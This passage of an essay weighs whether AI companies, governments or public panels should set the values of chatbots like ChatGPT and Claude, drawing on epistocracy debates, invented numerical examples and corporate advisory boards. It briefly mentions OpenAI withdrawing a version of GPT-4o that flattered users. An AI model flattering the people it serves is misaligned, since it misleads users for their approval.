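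How Gibbons's result applies to AI depends on who holds the power now. If AI companies do, doubt is a reason not to move decisions from Anthropic's or Google's staff to a public body, but if lawful governments do, doubt is a reason not to let the companies decide.

The case for letting companies set AI values is that they already do. OpenAI's staff decide when ChatGPT should volunteer a moral opinion, which no legislature has ever done. A public body that took over would be new, and nobody knows what biases its members would have. Users can judge the companies' choices by the models they use, but can only guess what a public body would choose.

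The case for governments is that companies are subject to laws that already settle many questions about what is harmful or forbidden. Legislatures decide whom an employer may refuse to hire, what a seller may claim about a medicine, and who may have certain chemicals. AI companies have their freedom only because legislators haven't yet restricted it. On this view, the companies are newcomers, since ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so they should have to show that their staff's judgement is better than what the law would otherwise provide.

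A defender of the companies can answer that free countries have long let private editors, not governments, decide what books and newspapers publish, so government control of a chatbot's opinions would be new. This is a good argument against a ministry that dictates how models discuss abortion. But a reader who disliked one newspaper could usually find another with different politics, whereas people in every country get their answers from a handful of models, and most of these lean the same way on American political questions.

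Different decisions therefore belong to different authorities. Governments were already setting rules on job discrimination and dangerous chemicals, so a company that wanted to relax the legal standard because it thought its staff knew better would face Gibbons's doubt. Companies and their users were already deciding whether a model should be warm or brisk. Nobody has an established claim to decide how one system should answer hundreds of millions of people about abortion, so the doubt does not protect anyone's authority on that question.

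Even where companies do count as the existing authority, they keep changing the arrangement. OpenAI's decision to let users override the rule on controlling side effects was itself a reform. By Gibbons's reasoning, unless OpenAI could show evidence, the public had no more reason to expect better decisions from the new version than from a citizens' proposal.

Gibbons admits that, on his argument, the case for any system depends on which one happens to prevail. This is especially uncomfortable in a fast-moving industry, where a company would gain the protection of being established simply by releasing a product before legislators react. The best reason to trust an existing institution is that people have watched it for a long time, and nobody has watched AI companies set values for long.

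### What democrats can say for the public

Defenders of democracy claim several advantages that would break the symmetry.

**The public includes the people affected.** *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?* (Vandamme 2019) considers Brennan's proposal for a council of citizens who have passed a competence exam. Vandamme grants that the council might be better at choosing means to an end. But he thinks good decisions must also be impartial, meaning that they don't favour some groups for arbitrary reasons, and even well-meaning council members may not know what it is like to be poor or an immigrant. He concedes that many people defend their own interests badly, but he doesn't think others can be trusted to do it better.

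Gibbons replies that caring about your interests doesn't help if you don't know what serves them. Steingrüber and Baum add that supporters of democratic AI must show that people would be better off with a say and explain cases where voters seem to act against their own interests. Despite these objections, Vandamme's argument still holds for many everyday questions about chatbots. For example, a deaf user knows better than a policy team whether an answer that tells her to phone a helpline is useful. His argument is weakest for people who can't vote, including children and foreigners, who are the people the Swiss votes harmed.

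**Voters can correct mistakes.** Vandamme distinguishes rulers who knowingly favour themselves from those who are biased in good faith. Elections deter the first and inform the second, because politicians who want votes have to listen to voters. He concedes that accountability works poorly in existing democracies, that money distorts it and that minorities often suffer. He claims only that accountability would be worse without elections.

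Market pressure can work faster than elections. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, while voters may wait years to remove a government. But customers correct only the faults they notice and dislike, and many of them enjoy flattery. Neither customers nor voters reliably correct a prejudice that most of them share. In Switzerland, immigrants were better protected when decision-makers had to give reasons to a court than when the public voted. An AI company could accept a similar duty by publishing its reasons for disputed rules and letting an outside body overturn those rules.

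**An equal say is valuable in itself.** On this view, people should share power equally even if they use it no better than experts would. Gibbons replies that an intrinsic value can't outweigh every bad result, since almost everyone accepts undemocratic decisions when they are needed to prevent a disaster. He is right that there is a limit, but he doesn't show that many decisions about AI reach it. A rule on nuclear weapons instructions might reach that limit, but a rule on how to discuss religion surely doesn't.

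The harder question is whether people have a right to an equal say over a company's product. Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising argument is that a model's values can coerce the people who use it. For this to favour democracy, they say, four things must be true:

- A model's values really can coerce its users.
- The coercion would be illegitimate.
- A democratic procedure could make it legitimate.
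- Expert decision-making could not prevent it.

The first condition probably doesn't hold for someone who can switch from Claude to Gemini in a minute, but it is more likely to hold for a benefits claimant whose government uses a single model to answer every query.

Gibbons accepts that democracies protect liberties better than other states and tend to be richer. He answers that their general record is little evidence about any particular reform, because a different group would be deciding different questions. Some expert institutions also have good records. Gibbons cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that independent central banks deliver lower inflation and steadier growth than those controlled by politicians. Jones makes similar claims for appointed city treasurers and judges over elected ones.

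The evidence on central banks may also be confounded. In the 1990s the economist Adam Posen argued that countries where powerful groups strongly opposed inflation both made their central banks independent and kept inflation low. If he was right, independence deserves less of the credit for low inflation. Even if Jones is right, central banks are a much better precedent for expert bodies that answer to a legislature than for AI companies, which appoint themselves. Legislators usually create a central bank and set its purpose, elected politicians choose or approve its governors, and anyone can look up the inflation rate. No public body gave OpenAI's staff the job of choosing ChatGPT's values, and no published number measures how well they do it.

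Gibbons's demand for specific evidence also applies to the companies. OpenAI's success at building models doesn't show that its staff choose good values for them. The closest thing to a direct comparison is Anthropic's 2023 experiment with rules from the public. Its results slightly favour the public, but it was a single experiment and the company's own researchers helped run it.

### Which public

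The discussion so far has treated "the public" as a single group, but ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have users all over the world. About 4 per cent of the world's people live in the United States, where the companies that make these models are based. American voters and legislators have lawful authority over the companies, but if they set the models' values, they would do so for a far larger number of people abroad who can't vote the legislators out. Of the advantages claimed for democracy, the power to vote out decision-makers is the hardest to extend across borders.

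A worldwide vote would include those people, but no institution exists to hold one, and its result would depend on how the organisers counted. In the Moral Machine data, the number of players in the countries that Awad and colleagues compared ranged from 101 to 448,125, so a simple average of all players mostly reflects the places where the game was popular. The countries fell into three broad groups, and players in the one that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia cared much less about sparing the young than players in Latin America did. A world majority would overrule one group or the other, and if Kazeev and Phan's surveys are a guide, it might overrule most of the West on homosexuality.

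Following each country's law would respect national democracies, but many governments aren't democratic, and some require models to endorse official claims. Kazeev and Phan would let a developer omit content when the law requires it, if the developer discloses the omission where it can. A developer that won't assert falsehoods would have to leave a country whose government insisted on them. Counting only the views of a model's users would leave out the job applicants it screens. Letting each user choose how a model behaves works for tone or religious observance, but not when one user wants help harassing another.

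Whose biases we should compare with the staff's therefore depends on the decision and the place. For a model that sorts job applications in Germany, German voters and courts are an obvious alternative to a company's policy team, and Germany already has laws against discrimination. The alternative is much harder to name when a gay sixteen-year-old in Lagos asks Claude whether something is wrong with him. Most Nigerian voters would probably want the model to discourage him and most American voters probably wouldn't, and he is too young to vote in either country.

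## Whether more diverse panels and boards answer the objection

No electorate is the obvious one to decide what Claude should tell the sixteen-year-old in Lagos, but a company could at least put people who have been in his position on the panel that writes its rules. Some supporters of diverse panels expect them to make better decisions. Others think the people a rule affects deserve a share in making it, even if the rule is no better as a result. Companies may mainly want the public to trust the result. A panel could achieve one of these aims without the others, and only better decisions would answer Estlund directly, because he disputes that knowledgeable people judge better.

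### What gender balance would change

In the earlier invented example, 70 per cent of the experts had the blind spot, which cut their scores from 70 per cent to 50, so experts averaged 56 per cent, against 58 for outsiders. Suppose now that 82 per cent of the experts are men, and that 72 per cent of the men and 61 per cent of the women have the blind spot. About 70 per cent of all the experts then have it, as before (0.82 × 72 + 0.18 × 61). A company picks a panel from these experts, with women as half its members.

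| Group | Share with the blind spot | Average right |
|---|---|---|
| Experts as they are | 70% | 56% |
| Panel, half women | 66.5% | 56.7% |
| Panel, all women | 61% | 57.8% |
| Experts left after a test that catches half of those with the blind spot | 54% | 59.2% |
| Outsiders | 10% | 58% |

Balancing the panel by gender barely helps, because most of the women have the blind spot too. Even an all-female panel does slightly worse than the outsiders. A panel beats the outsiders only if fewer than 60 per cent of its members have the blind spot. If the men's rate stays at 72 per cent, a balanced panel would need a rate below 48 per cent among its women. The balanced panel would also beat the outsiders if expertise added more than 11.3 points instead of 10, or if the blind spot took off less than 17.7 points instead of 20.

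Balance would work much better for a trait that sharply divides men from women. If only 30 per cent of the women had the blind spot, the balanced panel would score 59.8. But even when male and female experts differ sharply, a balanced panel may still not match the public. In Pew's survey, female experts were far less optimistic about AI than male experts, yet three times as optimistic as women in general.

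Screening experts for the blind spot itself helps more. A test that caught only half of the experts who have it, and wrongly excluded nobody, would be enough for the group to outperform the outsiders. But someone must first suspect the blind spot and find a way to test for it, which is by definition impossible for the latent and conjectural features that worried Estlund.

Averages also leave out discussion among panel members. If one member can point out what the others have missed, and they recognise it once they hear it, a panel needs only one person without the blind spot. Nine experts picked at random from the original group would include such a person 96 per cent of the time, and nine from a group that was half women would do so 97 per cent of the time, so gender balance adds almost nothing here either. The outcome depends almost entirely on whether the other members recognise a good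 point when they hear it.

A well-known 2004 result by Lu Hong and Scott Page shows that, under certain conditions, a varied group of problem-solvers beats a group of the best individual ones. The best solvers tend to search in similar ways and get stuck in the same places, whereas someone in a varied group can usually find a way on. Landa and Pevnick, in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, doubt that this carries over to bodies that make policy. Hong and Page's solvers agree on what the problem is and can always tell when a new proposal beats the last one, so bad suggestions do no harm. Those conditions roughly hold for people looking for contradictions in a draft rule, but not for people deciding what a model should say about abortion.

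### Who gets into the room

Balanced panels can still share an outlook because the same process picks all their members. Suppose a company wants eight psychologists to advise it on chatbots for teenagers. It finds four women and four men from five continents. A psychologist who thinks teenagers shouldn't use chatbots at all probably won't get an invitation, and might turn one down. Even if nobody at the company tries to rig the panel, the eight could then differ in every trait the company lists on its website and still agree on the question many parents care about most.

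People sometimes try to capture expert panels deliberately. Gibbons's *Epistocracy and the Problem of Political Capture* discusses the worry that whoever controls an expert body will give its power to their own supporters. A company's version would be milder, such as reappointing the critics who are pleasant to work with.

Even an honest search for people from disadvantaged groups tends to find the most advantaged members of those groups. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò describes a journalist who offered to hand him a story because she didn't know what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he was also a professor, and like her, he hadn't grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she was imagining. American immigration law favoured skilled workers, which helped his parents enter the country, and their advantages helped him into advanced classes and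 then university. He writes that if he had grown up in such a neighbourhood, the two of them probably wouldn't have been on the phone together.

The traits that get people onto a panel also make them unlike the people they are expected to represent, a pattern Ingham and Wiens found in tests of competence. One result is what Táíwò calls elite capture, in which a group's most advantaged members take control of its political agenda and resources. A company that wants a Nigerian view of its rules will probably find a lawyer or professor with excellent English, perhaps one who lives in London. She may know more about Lagos than anyone else on the panel, and Táíwò grants that deferring to such a person is often an improvement. But she may also have much the same education, income and attitude to religion as the staff who invited her, and the company will be tempted to report her opinion as Nigeria's.

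### Whether people who suffer injustice see it better

A stronger argument for including disadvantaged people is that they know things that others don't. Táíwò gives a textbook summary of this view, called standpoint epistemology: what people know depends on their social position, marginalised people have some advantages in gaining some kinds of knowledge, and research should take account of both. Someone whom landlords have turned away because of her surname may notice that a model's questions for prospective tenants single out immigrants, a problem that a policy team could miss.

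Estlund thinks this claim is open to the same doubt as Mill's. He imagines a country that lets rural people vote in fewer elections, purely to leave them free to farm. A critic might object that decisions will lack the special insight of rural voters. But rural voters might also be bound by tradition or irrationally fond of open spaces, so somebody could reasonably doubt that they judge better on the whole. Estlund says the same of victims of injustice, since suffering can bring damage along with insight. He doesn't specify the damage, but Táíwò mentions a possible example, the writer Sarah Schulman's observation that trauma can lead people to overstate harm and to treat other people's independence as a threat, much as a sense of superiority can.

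The best reply is that people's insight can justify hearing them without justifying giving them extra power, and that others can often check what they find. Táíwò describes what happened in Flint, Michigan, after the city changed its water supply in 2014. Within a month residents were reporting discoloured, foul-smelling water. The state's environmental department, which had fifty trained scientists, called the water safe and later produced a report that left out two contaminated samples. Residents collected their own samples and worked with scientists who had laboratories to test them, and the results discredited the department's report. The emergency manager who oversaw the switch was Black, like many of the residents, but this evidently didn't lead him to recognise the problem they had noticed.

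Flint's residents noticed a problem because they drank the water, and tests confirmed it, so nobody had to believe that they were wiser than the department in general. A company could likewise check the tenant's complaint by running the form with different surnames and comparing the results. Estlund's doubt remains where no such check exists. If the tenant argued that models should refuse to screen tenants at all, small landlords would disagree, and her experience alone couldn't show that she had weighed their interests fairly.

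### When shared background helps

The political scientist Jane Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, identifies four situations in which a disadvantaged group benefits most from having representatives who share its members' experiences. Two concern the quality of decisions. When a group distrusts those in power, its members talk more easily to someone like themselves. When a group hasn't yet worked out its interests on an issue, a representative with the same experiences can respond to questions that nobody raised in the campaign. The other two concern the group's standing. When people have long doubted a group's ability to rule, seeing its members in office changes what others think possible. After a history of discrimination, having members in office can also strengthen the group's attachment to the political system.

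AI is an unusually good example of unsettled interests, since few people have formed a view on how a chatbot should talk to someone in prison or to a new mother who can't sleep. Mansbridge's *"A Contingent 'Yes'" Revisited* (2023) gives the example of Black women in Congress who formed a caucus on maternal health, an issue on which parties had hardly taken positions. Similarly, members of an AI panel who had been in prison might raise questions nobody had thought to put on the agenda.

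One such member is rarely enough. Mansbridge says that in theory one person can supply a missing perspective, but people are more willing to defend a minority view, and the majority takes it more seriously, when several people hold it. Members of a group also disagree with each other. She argues that a Congress with two Black members who held quite different positions represented Black Americans better than a Congress with only one of them. One Nigerian panel member can't represent both the boy in Lagos and the parents who would want Claude to discourage him.

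Critics of this kind of representation ask which groups should count, since some traits, such as red hair, don't warrant seats. Mansbridge answers that a group should have a voice, at least in discussion, when its experience is relevant to the decision, as left-handed people's is to the design of surgical instruments. By that test AI companies should look closely at education, because the data on AI hiring are more lopsided by degree than by gender. Mansbridge notes that few legislators in rich democracies now come from the working class, and the share on expert AI panels is probably even smaller. But a panel that corrected for education would no longer be an expert panel, because education is a large part of what qualifies its members.

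Fairness requires more than relevance. Where interests conflict, Mansbridge thinks each group should have votes in proportion to its numbers. On a nine-person panel for the whole world, Americans would be entitled to about a third of a seat. No small panel can be fair in this sense to all of a model's users, although it can be fairer than a group made up only of Californians. A seat also gives little power if the company can ignore the panel. The members of a fair panel might still share a blind spot, so its fairness would give the public a separate reason to accept its rules but would not show that the rules were good.

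Trust may improve a panel's decisions. Mansbridge cites a field experiment by David Broockman in which Black state legislators were more likely than others to answer a Black citizen who asked for help, even one from outside their district. If people tell a panel member things they wouldn't tell a company, the panel learns more. But a shared background can also make people complacent, because they assume that someone is looking after their interests. Mansbridge also accepts Katherine Tate's point that Black Americans feel better represented by Black legislators but don't become more trusting of the system as a whole. A company that appointed a varied panel to look trustworthy would not answer the demographic objection, and might make people slower to raise it.

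### Boards that companies have set up

In March 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, eight people it had chosen to advise it on the ethics of AI. They were to meet four times that year and had no decision-making power. They included computer scientists, a philosopher, a former American diplomat and Kay Coles James, a Black conservative who ran the Heritage Foundation. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against James because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. One member withdrew, and Google abolished the council little more than a week after announcing it, before it had met.

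James made the council more diverse in race, sex and politics, but the employees objected to her politics. Their argument was serious, since the council's advice might have affected transgender people. Still, if a company's employees can force a panel to close over one member's politics, they can exclude views that few of them share.

Meta's Oversight Board began hearing cases in 2020. Meta chose the four co-chairs, then worked with them to choose the other founding members, and it funds the board through a trust. The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations don't. Its members come from many countries, but most are lawyers, academics, journalists or former officials, so they vary more in nationality than in education.

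That range probably helped in 2024, when the board considered the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr". Meta had treated the word as praise whenever someone used it about a person on its list of dangerous individuals, and it removed more posts over this word than any other. The board said the word has several meanings and recommended ending the blanket ban, and Meta largely agreed. But in January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, and the board later criticised it for announcing the changes hastily. So the board can change how Meta treats a particular word, but Meta can still rewrite its broader policies. The board's rulings also concern posts, not how Meta trains its models.

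OpenAI announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025. Its eight members, most of them at American institutions, study subjects such as mental health and how children use technology. OpenAI picked them and said it remained responsible for its own decisions. They know things about distressed teenagers that few people who write model specifications know, which is a good reason to consult them. But the company didn't commit to publishing their advice, so outsiders can't tell when it goes against it.

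Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested members help to choose the company's directors, has the most formal power of these bodies. Anthropic chose the first five trustees, named in 2023, and the trustees choose their successors in consultation with the company. The original five differed in sex, ethnicity and profession, with experience ranging from global health to national security. But one ran an effective altruist organisation, another had been a senior manager at GiveWell, a charity evaluator closely tied to that movement, and a third was a leading alignment researcher. These backgrounds would have done little to reassure anyone who worried that Anthropic's staff gave too much weight to catastrophe. Later appointments have widened the range of backgrounds. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the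 trust without the trustees' consent.

The outside evaluators METR and Apollo Research have better access to OpenAI's models than most advisory boards do. But OpenAI chose them, they belong to the small field of AI safety, and they test what models do rather than decide what models should value. Anthropic may have done more to widen its range of outlooks by consulting religious scholars, since the safety researchers in Berg and colleagues' survey scored low on valuing custom and authority. But Anthropic also chose those scholars, and they could only advise.

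### Lotteries, screening and removal

A company could draw names at random instead of choosing its own critics. Lotteries avoid selection bias if everyone drawn takes part, and Ingham and Wiens think this requires either compulsion or generous pay. Otherwise the people who turn up may be those who already care about the subject. The organisers of Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, invited 30,000 households and received fewer than 2,000 replies. They then chose about 110 people to match the population by age, sex, ethnicity, education and where they lived, and also by how worried they were about climate change. They could correct for that opinion directly only because pollsters had measured it in the whole population.

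Ingham and Wiens point out that the organisers of a lottery can also reintroduce their own bias through the briefing material. If a company's policy staff taught the members what a model specification is for, the members might pick up the staff's blind spots along with their knowledge. Randomly chosen members also have less practice. Mansbridge, who studied town meetings in New England, thinks a random assembly would be a plausible but far from ideal legislature.

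Landa and Pevnick have a different worry about assemblies that handle one issue at a time. The best health policy may cost too much once other needs are considered, and the same people may lose out in every decision. For example, an assembly on self-harm might reasonably tell a model to alert parents more often, and an assembly on privacy might reasonably tell it to alert them less often.

Gibbons suggests keeping experts but screening them more finely. He argues that motivation, not knowledge, makes partisans reason badly. If so, a body might be able to find people who know a lot and aren't partisan. An AI company could show candidates pairs of cases that differ only in which party they favour, and hire those who rule the same way on both cases in each pair. In the invented example, screening out a little over a third of the experts with the blind spot would be enough for the remaining experts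 to match the outsiders.

Such a test catches only the biases its authors thought of. It would detect party loyalty but might miss a habit of treating religious rules as family conflict, especially if its authors shared that habit. Kogelmann adds that an exam can't show whether somebody is motivated to decide morally. Candidates who want the job will also learn to give matching answers. Gibbons himself concedes that nobody has shown that very well-informed people reason better about politics than others do.

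Landa and Pevnick's own proposal relies more on the power to remove officials than on the choice of who enters. They argue that elections can filter out a bias even if nobody identified it beforehand. Voters who see bad results replace the officials responsible, some of the replacements will lack the bias, and those tend to survive the next election. In the invented example, suppose that each year outsiders notice the bad results of half the panel members with the blind spot and dismiss only those members, and new experts from the same pool replace them. The share with the blind spot falls from 70 per cent to 59.5 after one year and about 51 after two. The panel's average rises from 56 to 58.1 and then to 59.9, past the outsiders, though nobody balanced the panel or screened its members.

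Accountability to outsiders corrects bias only if they can see the results, know whom to blame, and mostly don't share the bias. Swiss voters who were prejudiced against Turkish applicants would have re-elected officials who acted on that prejudice. Landa and Pevnick admit that a majority may ignore an official's bias against a minority, and they describe what well-designed elections could do, not what existing ones achieve. They also think that term limits weaken the filter, which is a reason against rotating advisers off a panel after a fixed term.

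AI companies meet few of these conditions. Users can often judge an answer more easily than a rule, as the deaf user can when a model tells her to phone a helpline. But OpenAI says a broad group from several departments approves its Model Spec, so an outsider who disliked a rule wouldn't know whom to hold responsible. Anthropic names the lead authors of Claude's constitution, but the public can't remove them.

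A company could let randomly drawn users remove the people who approve its rules. It would name those approvers, publish complaints about the results, and pay the users to vote each year on which approvers to keep. The users wouldn't have to write rules, the task where their lack of practice would matter most, and they could dismiss an approver even if they couldn't say what was wrong with her outlook. Someone outside the company would have to run the draw and the briefing. The draw would also have to include job applicants and benefits claimants whose cases a model handles, because approvers who answer only to paying customers have little reason to notice anyone else.
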